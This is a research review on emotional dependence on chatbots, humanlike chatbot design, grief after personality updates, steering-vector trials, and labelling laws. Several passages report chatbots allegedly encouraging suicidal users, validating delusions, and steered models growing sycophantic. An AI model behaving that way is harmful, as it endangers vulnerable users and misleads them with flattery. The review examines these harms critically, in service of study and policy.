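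Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia argue that some people are developing addictive patterns of chatbot use that affect their daily lives, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). They suspect that part of the attraction is "genie-like", because a chatbot grants almost any request at once. This explanation doesn't depend much on anthropomorphism. A user may want a celebrity who is in love with her, which requires at least pretending that someone is there, or just a tireless research assistant.

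Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports on another team's study of 318 posts about teenagers' struggles to give up chatbots. The posts contained all six components that psychologists associate with behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, relapse after attempts to stop, and conflict between wanting to continue and feeling bad about it. These symptoms are closer to Yan's test of impaired control than feeling understood is, and they are hard to dismiss as ordinary fondness. But finding all six across the 318 posts doesn't show that any one teenager had them all.

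The two camps are partly answering different questions. Impram and colleagues ask whether research has established a distinct condition, while the others ask whether some people are suffering. A teenager who has relapsed three times and feels wretched about it has a problem, whatever psychologists call it. Caution about the label makes more sense for a typical user who scores high on a questionnaire, and *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* advises such caution for its own dependence scale.

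Neither side has settled whether seeing a mind in a chatbot contributes to dependence. Impram and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as separate from attachment, and the accounts of harm mostly describe what people did and felt, without measuring what they believed about the chatbot.

### Grief after an update

When a company suddenly changes a chatbot's personality, researchers can study how people react to losing a companion. Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two such changes (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The update also affected adults outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering.

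| | Replika forum | ChatGPT forum |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts in the 30 days before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts in the 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the surge in complaints. But contented users have little reason to post and an upset user may post every day for a week, so the share of negative posts could rise steeply even if only a small minority of users minded the updates. The mentions of mental health were words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which people use loosely as well as when they are in real danger.

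Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". This is some of the best evidence that people treat a particular chatbot as an individual. A person who saw ChatGPT purely as a tool might complain that it had got worse, but probably wouldn't say it was gone.

This grief still doesn't prove that they believed the chatbot had a mind. People also grieve when a long-running television series ends or their childhood home is demolished, and Peters's list of attitudes includes treating a chatbot as one would a fictional character. If Milo changed overnight, Ruth might write the same post whether she was mourning a being that she thought could feel or the one reliable comfort in her evening. Reactions were stronger on the Replika forum, as we would expect if people there were more attached, but that update also removed a sexual feature that users valued.

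The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief, anger and distress in the Replika episode to withdrawal, but notes that they may not meet the criteria for a clinical diagnosis. Distress after a loss is a poor test of addiction because people also feel it when a healthy relationship ends. It fits the strict definition of attachment at least as well, since suffering on separation is one of its four elements.

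How a person adapts after a chatbot changes may be more informative than how upset she is at first. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes looking for people who repeatedly fail to adjust when a particular AI relationship changes, and who suffer lasting distress or disruption to their lives as a result. It presents this as an idea to test, not an established syndrome. By this standard, Ruth would have a problem if she were still unable to settle months after the update, but not merely because she cried on the first night.

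De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can make people more resilient, and doesn't regard it as a problem in itself. But he warns that it makes users vulnerable to the company's decisions. That danger depends on how much the companion matters to them, and it would exist even if they understood perfectly how the software worked.

### Deaths and delusions

The most serious allegations are in lawsuits claiming that chatbots reinforced the suicidal thoughts of vulnerable users who later died. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) describe several of these lawsuits in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They note that courts have yet to decide the claims, and warn that such cases are neither representative of users nor proof of cause. JCOTS, a commission of the Virginia legislature, covers the litigation alongside emotional and relational harms in its *2026 AI Chatbots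 Report* (2026).

A court case can reveal what a chatbot wrote to a person in crisis, which no survey can. If the transcript shows the chatbot encouraging him to harm himself, that is a dangerous failure, however rare. The transcript is much weaker evidence that he believed the chatbot had a mind, even if he told it he loved it.

The effect of such a belief is even harder to determine. Encouragement to self-harm could endanger a desperate person even if he regarded the chatbot as a machine, but it might carry more weight if he thought it came from someone who cared about him. To separate the effect of the belief from that of the messages, we would need to know what the same person would have done if he had received the same messages but held a different belief, and no investigation can establish that.

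Anthropomorphism seems more directly connected to delusions, because some delusions are about a mind in the machine. In one hypothetical case, a man becomes convinced that a conscious being is trapped inside his chatbot and has chosen him to free it. In another, a man becomes convinced that his neighbours are poisoning his water, and his chatbot keeps agreeing with him. The first man's belief is an extreme form of anthropomorphism, though it may be a symptom of his illness rather than its cause. For the chatbot to reinforce the second man's delusion, he only needs to think that it is well informed.

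The mechanism researchers mention most often is that a chatbot validates what the user already believes, which would work in both cases. Diel and colleagues found only seven articles specifically on delusions or psychosis among the 119 they reviewed, and they describe this literature as largely conceptual. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* suggests that a dependent relationship with a chatbot may add to the risk of psychosis. It bases this on a comparison with behavioural addictions, since chatbots are always available, respond quickly and personally, and carry little risk of rejection. The hypothesis is reasonable, but an analogy can't show that the relationship with the chatbot, or believing that it has a mind, brings on psychosis.

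A collection of cases also can't show how common these harms are. Suppose that ten million people in a country use chatbots, and that every year one adult in 5,000 has a first delusional episode for reasons unrelated to chatbots. About 2,000 users would have an episode each year, and many would probably talk to their chatbot about it. Journalists could find dozens of alarming transcripts even if chatbots had caused none of the episodes, and the transcripts might look much the same if chatbots had caused another 500.

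OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe mental distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. The estimate comes from the company's own automated classifiers. It doesn't show how much of this distress ChatGPT caused, which would require comparing users with similar people who don't use it.

Showing that anthropomorphism is linked to harm also requires comparing the beliefs of people who were harmed with those of people who weren't. In the ten-country study, 68% of participants rated a chatbot as humanlike after one short chat. If 68% of people harmed by chatbots had seen them as humanlike, that would match the rate in the study, so it would not by itself suggest a link.

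## What happens when people use more humanlike chatbots for weeks?

Trials that assign each person a chatbot and follow everyone for weeks can do much better than surveys at testing whether humanlike chatbots make people dependent. Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran the most detailed of these trials, with 3,534 UK adults between April and June 2025.

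In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people used it in a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later. Participants in both trials talked to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Llama 3.1, Meta's language model. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have lived through things, gradually disclosed more about itself and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (either personal and emotional matters or UK politics) and whether the chatbot could draw on summaries of earlier conversations.

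### A dial inside the model

People usually change a chatbot's manner by giving it written instructions, but a user can undo these by typing something like "talk to me like we're close friends". Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers before the model chooses its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's numbers at one layer to push its replies towards a particular trait.

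The researchers trained their vector on nearly 16,000 examples, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

The dose, written λ (lambda), is the number by which the researchers multiply the vector before adding it to a layer's numbers. Suppose a layer held only two numbers, 2.0 and 5.0, and the vector was 0.4 and −0.2. A λ of 1 would change the layer's numbers to 2.4 and 4.8, a λ of 0.5 to 2.2 and 4.9, and a λ of −1 to 1.6 and 5.2. A λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged. Real layers hold thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The five versions in the trials had λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

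In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, but hardly less coherent. The researchers also tested the models with simulated users who demanded a different manner halfway through a conversation. Strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points. Participants in the trials were therefore unlikely to change their chatbot's assigned style by asking it to behave differently.

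### What changed over four weeks

The table compares people who used one of the two relationship-seeking versions with people who used one of the two relationship-avoiding versions. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | +10.3 |
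| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

These are gaps between two opposite styles. Someone who swapped an ordinary chatbot for a relationship-seeking one would probably change less.

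After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Over time, people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging, at about the same rate.

By contrast, sadness at stopping rose over the month in all groups, and a little faster in those with relationship-seeking chatbots. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. They were also about to lose a paid daily task, which may have saddened some of them, but every group lost the same task, so this can't explain the differences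 between groups.

Fading excitement and growing attachment aren't necessarily a bad sign, since people can enjoy a long marriage less than its first month and still dread losing their partner. Kirk and colleagues worry because users also felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Feeling understood might have justified the attachment, but it was fading as the attachment grew.

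The evidence on behaviour is less clear. At the end of the trial, the researchers announced that the servers would shut down and let participants either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so participants received nothing extra for the time they spent saying goodbye. The 44% who did so had reported far more sadness than those who finished at once (65.6 against 35.9). But the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups said goodbye at similar rates, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. Nearly 16% of that version's users felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

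Using relationship-seeking AI for four weeks had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and social connection). The groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and the margins of error rule out an average effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Relationship-seeking chatbots did lift people's mood by 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this boost also shrank with time.

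This model is probably not the only chatbot that fails to relieve loneliness. In a trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned some first-year students to text another first-year student and others to text Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Only texting a human reduced loneliness over time.

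The topic of conversation mattered about as much as the chatbot's manner, and for some outcomes more. Discussing personal and emotional matters, rather than politics, raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 7.5 points and made them rely on the chatbot more. This suggests that Ruth might come to rely on a fairly plain chatbot if she talked to it about her troubles.

### What people came to believe

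The last two rows of the table are the most direct evidence in these trials that a chatbot's behaviour can cause anthropomorphism. For the first, participants rated how conscious AI assistants *seem* when people interact with them. For the second, they rated whether AI assistants really are conscious, have emotions, know that they exist, feel upset when insulted and feel pleased when thanked. The second measure covers attribution of experience, which has been hard to change in short experiments. In Allen and Caviola's experiment, for example, an AI's vivid displays of suffering did little to convince people that it was sentient.

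Most participants in the four-week trial still thought AI wasn't truly conscious, but those with relationship-seeking chatbots were less sure. Among people who had only one session, the corresponding difference a month later was 0.9 points and not significant. Either people need repeated contact before they change their minds about AI in general, or one conversation does change their minds but the effect wears off. The researchers favour the first explanation, but they measured these beliefs only at the end, so they can't rule out the second.

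### The peak at a moderate dose

Liking, attachment, the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend and the wish for AI companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5. The most relationship-seeking version, at λ = 1, was less appealing, and people grew less attached to it. This suggests that more humanlike behaviour does not always draw people in more.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the idea that a robot becomes unsettling when it looks almost human. A chatbot that gushes about its feelings or reminisces about its childhood may strike people as false. Poor writing is a less likely explanation, since the preliminary study found that coherence dropped little at that dose.

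Kadambi and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the warmth of Google's Gemini. Participants rated a moderately warm version about one point more humanlike than a cold one on a seven-point scale, but they did not rate an even warmer version significantly higher than the moderate one. The researchers then varied two kinds of empathy, sharing the user's feelings and understanding them. Each made the chatbot seem more humanlike, but the effect levelled off by the middle setting. However, participants rated only brief exchanges, and their ratings levelled off without clearly falling.

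Commercial models may be close to this peak. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored about the same as their own chatbot at λ = 0.28, roughly halfway between the unsteered version and the one people became most attached to. This comparison is based on single replies to 100 test prompts, so it doesn't show how the same models behave over a month or where models from late 2026 would fall.

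### Wanting without liking

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something they no longer like, as when a gambler feels compelled to keep playing long after it has stopped being fun.

To look for this pattern, Kirk and colleagues estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed over time. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the chatbot, and wanting by weekly ratings of sadness about stopping. They then grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down.

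| | Sadness at stopping rose | Sadness at stopping fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Twenty-three percent of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign that dependency may be forming.

They expressed the effect of the chatbot's style on this profile as a "number needed to harm", which doctors use for the side effects of drugs. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots, so roughly 4 extra people in every 100 would show the profile. The published odds ratio implies that the share rose from about 21% to about 25%.

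The number was 11 for people who both had a relationship-seeking chatbot and talked about emotional matters, compared with people who had a relationship-avoiding one and talked about politics. That means about 9 extra people in every 100 (1 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.091), an increase from roughly 18% to 27%. Ruth's use of Milo is closest to that of the first group.

The statistical tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an increase in risk. This halves the p-value of a two-sided test when the result is in the expected direction. The p-value for the relationship-seeking style alone was 0.025, so a two-sided test would give about 0.05, which is the usual threshold. The combined result is stronger, since its p-value would rise only from 0.002 to 0.004.

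The larger problem is that the profile counts the direction of each trend but not its size, so a person whose liking fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly belongs to the 23%. Liking fell for about 41% of people and sadness rose for about 68%. If the two had been unrelated, about 28% of participants (0.41 × 0.68) would have had the profile by chance. The actual share was lower because people's liking and wanting tended to move together. The 23% therefore doesn't show that a special group had begun to crave something they no longer enjoyed.

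Fading novelty alone could also explain the extra 4 people in 100. Sadness tended to rise whichever chatbot people had, while liking tended to fall only with the relationship-seeking versions, so more users of those versions would end up in the bottom-left corner.

The profile doesn't amount to a clinical state, since it doesn't require loss of control or actual harm, as Yan's test of dependence does. Someone could feel a little sadder each Friday that a daily conversation is over, yet stop using the chatbot on the last day and never think of it again.

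### Text, voice and the minutes people chose

The other large trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some people chose their own topics, some got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and some got a daily impersonal prompt, such as discussing how historical events shaped technology.

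The latest version of the paper reports no significant effect of any of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever condition they were in.

News coverage and later papers often cite a different result. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the condition affected how much time people spent. Users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while text users averaged 4.4, which was less than the five minutes they had agreed to. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen text users, which brings back the self-selection that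 random assignment had removed.

The trial is also a weaker test of humanlike design than it looks. A voice seems more human than text, but the text chatbot showed empathy in about 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People who typed also disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke. If a voice and an empathetic style both encourage attachment, their effects could have partly cancelled out when the conditions were compared.

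This may be one reason why Kirk and colleagues found effects on attachment and Fang and colleagues didn't. Another is that the steering vector produced much more extreme differences in the chatbot's behaviour. Dependence in the MIT trial was also very low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, and a chatbot that made a few people more dependent would barely change the average. Neither trial found that a more humanlike chatbot affected loneliness or social life.

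### Is heavy use a cause or a symptom?

Both trials seem to have found that a larger dose has a larger effect, at least up to a point, but "dose" means different things in them. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the dose, λ. In the MIT trial, the dose was how long people chose to talk, which ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day.

MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the trial's design can't establish whether duration of use, or people's perceptions of the AI, caused the outcomes. The researchers adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but that can't account for what happened to them during the month. Suppose a participant's boyfriend leaves her in the second week. She talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every evening, and at the end of the month she reports feeling lonelier, seeing fewer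 people and needing the chatbot more. Her results would fit the trial's pattern, although the chatbot didn't cause the breakup.

In a companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed activity on the platform, surveyed more than 4,000 users and examined about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Heavy users, such as those in the top tenth, showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less social contact. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Researchers who recruit from the general public will meet few of them, so they could find an average effect near zero even if the effect on this minority is substantial. However, the usage data have the same weakness as the MIT correlation.

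Emotional isolation and using chatbots for company may each increase the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Folk and Dunn found that people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and that people who used them more for company felt more isolated four months later. But something else, such as a long illness or a move to a new city, could produce both patterns.

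An experiment on use itself gives stronger evidence. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning some to stop for two weeks and others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. If the groups started out equally lonely, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would then be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people face to face. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

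Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that, without AI, they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. Even if people don't see a mind in a chatbot, it can apparently leave them slightly lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have discussed with someone.

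The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. People in the two-week group could earn $80 for staying away from AI, while the others could earn less than $6. In the one-day group, 26% missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing answers.

The benefit of stopping was unrelated to how much time people said they spent with AI each day, but was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. This complicates the MIT finding, because if every extra minute with a chatbot made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The lack of a link with daily use gives some support to the idea that heavy users in the MIT trial differed from the others in ways that the chatbot hadn't caused. However, people estimate their own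 screen time badly, so the study could have missed a real link.

Evidence over longer periods is still observational. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers link to less contact with other people. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and the missing 63% could include both those who lost interest and those who were doing worst. About a quarter of those who answered had stopped using chatbots altogether. Relationships with companion chatbots can evidently end without any intervention, as most did in the 21-day Replika trial.

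### Warmth, flattery or belief?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots made people more attached and made AI seem more conscious. The trial can't show whether seeing a mind in the chatbot caused the attachment, because the steering vector changed many things at once. As λ rose, the chatbot became warmer and funnier, disclosed more about itself, showed more interest in the user and claimed more often to have feelings and experiences.

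People who got the relationship-seeking version could score higher on both attachment and belief in the chatbot's consciousness even if neither influenced the other. For example, the jokes might have made people fond of the chatbot, while the claims of lived experience made them think it was conscious. Statistical adjustment wouldn't solve this problem, because attachment and belief are both outcomes of the same set of behaviours. The researchers also measured beliefs about consciousness only at the end, after people had spent four weeks with the chatbot and could already have become attached.

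The dose results give a reason to doubt that belief explains all of the attachment. Belief that AI is conscious rose steadily with λ up to the strongest dose, but attachment peaked at the moderate dose. If belief were the only cause, attachment should have been highest at the strongest dose too. Belief could still have contributed, with the falseness of the strongest version outweighing its effect.

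A chatbot that drew on earlier conversations also made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious, and it seemed slightly more like a friend. Memory had few other effects, although participants clearly noticed it. The relationship-seeking versions gave people an impression of being remembered even when the chatbot had no access to past conversations, so Ruth may feel that Milo knows her partly because of its tone.

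Flattery may also have contributed to people's attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested their steered models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. The average score rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than they used in the trials. People may have grown attached to a chatbot because it took their side, which a plain search engine could in principle do too.

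One trial varied sycophancy separately. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI, a condition the MIT trial lacked. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. As the title indicates, the researchers concluded that sycophancy changed how participants experienced other people in their lives. Sycophancy can therefore have social effects of its own, and it may have caused some of the effects in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

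No trial covered here tested, over several weeks, the effect of a chatbot claiming to have feelings while its warmth and flattery stayed constant. The closest evidence comes from participants' ratings in the MIT trial. According to the March 2025 version, people who thought the chatbot *shared* their emotions were more dependent on it at the end, while people who thought it *recognised* their distress and expressed concern spent more time with other people. This resembles the distinction between attributing experience and attributing intelligence, and it suggests that attributing experience may be the greater concern.

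But both associations were small, and they were two among many that Fang and colleagues explored. The researchers also collected these ratings, and the ratings of trust, at the end of the trial, so we don't know from them what people thought before they became dependent. The link between trust and dependence that Fabes and colleagues cite therefore doesn't show that people who trusted the chatbot from the start were more likely to become dependent.

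## Do labels, reminders and education reduce the risk?

The easiest way to make a humanlike chatbot safer is to tell people it's an AI, because a company can add a line of text to an app without retraining the model or changing its personality. An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that one disclosure at the start isn't enough, and that users need frequent reminders during a conversation that they are talking to an AI system with clear limits.

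The idea behind reminders is that people become attached partly because they lose sight of what they are talking to. A reminder can help in this way only if the user notices it, it corrects something she believes, and her attachment depends on that belief. Any of these conditions can fail. A charity chatbot named "Jessie (bot)" still seemed human to about a third of people. Ruth would probably notice a banner on her screen, but she would learn nothing new from it. She downloaded Milo from an app store and has never thought it was a person. She believes it is a program that understands her and can feel hurt, and "Milo is not a human" doesn't contradict that, since a dog isn't human either and can feel hurt.

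Attachment also doesn't seem to require confusion about what a chatbot is. People in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to a chatbot and still grew attached to it. The companion-app users whom Huang and Lan interviewed often knew that their chatbots had no consciousness.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, is quoted in The Independent as saying that "the evidence does not currently support" the idea that reminding users a chatbot isn't human prevents attachment, though she accepts that it sounds plausible. Her co-author Celeste Campos-Castillo, of Michigan State University, suggests that people may confide in a chatbot *because* it isn't human, since they don't expect it to judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. For these users, a reminder would restate what attracted them.

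### Closeness under an honest label

In spring 2024, Kleinert and colleagues recruited 492 students in Germany, aged 18 to 35, for two randomized studies of how a label affects people's feelings of closeness. Each participant spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to eight questions with a partner, a procedure psychologists developed to make strangers feel close quickly. Some pairs made small talk, while others had a "deep talk" about subjects such as their most treasured memory.

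The exchange looked live, but the researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance. Half came from real students, and Google's PaLM 2 language model wrote the other half in the roles of six invented students. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping.

In the first study, all 322 participants thought their partner was human. After deep talk, they felt closer to the AI (4.48 on the nine-point scale) than to the real students (3.85). A randomly chosen person from the AI group would report more closeness than one from the human group about 60% of the time. After small talk, participants felt slightly closer to the real students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI's deep-talk answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people than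 the students' answers did, and participants tended to feel closer to partners who used more of these words.

The second study covered only deep talk and added 170 people who were told their partner was an AI, although about half of them read the real students' answers. The table shows average closeness afterwards. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages.

| Who wrote the answers | Partner labelled "human" | Partner labelled "AI" |
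|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Real students | 3.85 | about 3.7 |

Overall, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 and accounted for about 1.5% of the variation between people. Someone who saw the human label would report more closeness than someone who saw the AI label about 57% of the time.

The paper's title states that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The AI's lead disappeared when it was labelled as AI, but the direct test of whether the label changed that lead was not significant (p = 0.155). The claim may well be right, but the study was too small to establish it. The evidence that the AI label lowers closeness in general is somewhat stronger (p = 0.028).

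People still grew closer to a partner they thought was an AI. Over the eight questions, closeness rose by 1.03 points under the AI label, about 85% of the 1.21-point rise under the human label. More than half of the final gap existed before the deep talk began, when participants had exchanged only basic details such as names and home towns. The label seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it limited the later increase. Participants also wrote less to a supposed AI (182 words, compared with 198), though just as large a share of their words was personal.

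The label might have had a larger effect if the answers had been consistent with it. PaLM 2 was playing a 25-year-old student, so even people who knew they were dealing with an AI read about a life it had never lived. Many companion apps also combine a notice with a persona. Milo, for example, might be labeled an AI on its settings page but describe a childhood by the sea in its messages.

These results support honest labelling, but mainly because people have a right to know whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot. If a fraudster passes a chatbot off as a woman to get money from a lonely man, a label would expose the deception. But people who chose a companion chatbot have had the label from the start, and any feelings they have for it developed anyway. The experiment also lasted only 15 minutes and excluded students with mental health problems, so it provides little evidence about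 the users who cause most concern.

### When a reminder might hurt

Campos-Castillo and Laestadius argue that reminders could be harmful as well as ineffective. Their commentary appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, according to Michigan State University (2026). They draw on research into what the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee calls a "bittersweet paradox", in which people get comfort from a chatbot but are saddened to know it isn't human. A reminder brings this to mind, perhaps when they most need comfort.

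The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* warns that a reminder could deepen the distress of someone who has turned to a chatbot out of loneliness, but might be less harmful in a less emotional conversation. By contrast, the Undark article recommends frequent reminders as part of handling emotionally sensitive conversations.

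Their most serious concern is that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to be with the chatbot and is reminded that it can't be reached in this world. They mention a young person whose final message before dying by suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot. The message shows that a user can have such a wish, but not that a reminder prompted it. One case also can't show whether reminders would endanger more people than they protect.

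The milder version of the argument is easier to believe. After Replika and ChatGPT changed abruptly, many users wrote about their chatbot as if they had lost someone. Like those updates, a reminder confronts users with the fact that their confidant is a product. But the updates also took away a personality that people valued, and a reminder doesn't, so we would expect a weaker reaction to it.

Kleinert and colleagues didn't test this argument, because they measured closeness, not distress. A fair test would compare a reminder that the chatbot isn't human with an equally intrusive message that says only how long the user has been talking. If both groups cut their use equally, the interruption would explain the reduction, and companies could drop the wording that may distress users. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius present their concerns as a reason to study how to phrase and time reminders,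 not as proof that reminders should stop.

### Teaching people how chatbots work

Education should work better than a banner, because it explains why a chatbot can write "I missed you" when nobody missed the user. But the short explanatory video that Chen and colleagues tested didn't lower people's ratings of language models' minds. A lesson might still have more effect on someone like Ruth, because her beliefs need more correction than the general public's.

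What a lesson should teach depends on the harm it is meant to reduce. In the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought ChatGPT could feel followed its advice less, if anything. If that link were causal, persuading people that ChatGPT has no feelings, without changing how intelligent they thought it was, would make them follow its advice slightly more. Teaching people where chatbots go wrong and how to check them would make more sense for reducing over-reliance. There is slight evidence that this is possible, since viewers of Chen and colleagues' machine video were a little better at rejecting answers that contradicted their own explanations.

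Emotional dependence is harder to reduce through education. Ruth could understand how Milo produces a sentence and still find that only Milo can calm her after a bad day. Facts about the product might help her more, for example that the company can change Milo's personality overnight, or that a companion that nearly always takes her side is a poor source of advice about her quarrel with her brother. Testing whether such lessons change behaviour requires trials that follow people for weeks, because a questionnaire given straight after a lesson mostly measures whether they were listening.

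### What the laws require

Lawmakers have not waited for such trials. The table shows the main American rules on notices and limits as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Requirement | Whom it covers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | All users | Since November 5, 2025 |
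| California, SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | All users | Since January 1, 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Users known to be under 18 | From January 1, 2026 until the end of the year |
| New York, S9051B | Ban on 12 features, including suggestions that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Under-18s, and anyone not shown to be an adult | From January 1, 2027 |
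| California, SB 1119 | Periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI, and default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day | Under-18s, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | From July 1, 2027 |

New York's notice rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), is based on the assumption that every user needs to be told they are talking to a chatbot. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company must notify an adult only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. An earlier version would have required reminders for everyone every three hours, and an analysis for the California Legislature records that the bill lost some of its support because this and other provisions were removed. Judging by the evidence about closeness, California's narrower rule for adults loses little, because it drops the notice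 only where people already know they are talking to a chatbot.

New York's notice is also meant to break up long sessions. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists it under "Interrupt extended use". But the law only requires the notice to say that the user isn't communicating with a human, not to suggest a break. SB 243 does require that suggestion, though only for minors.

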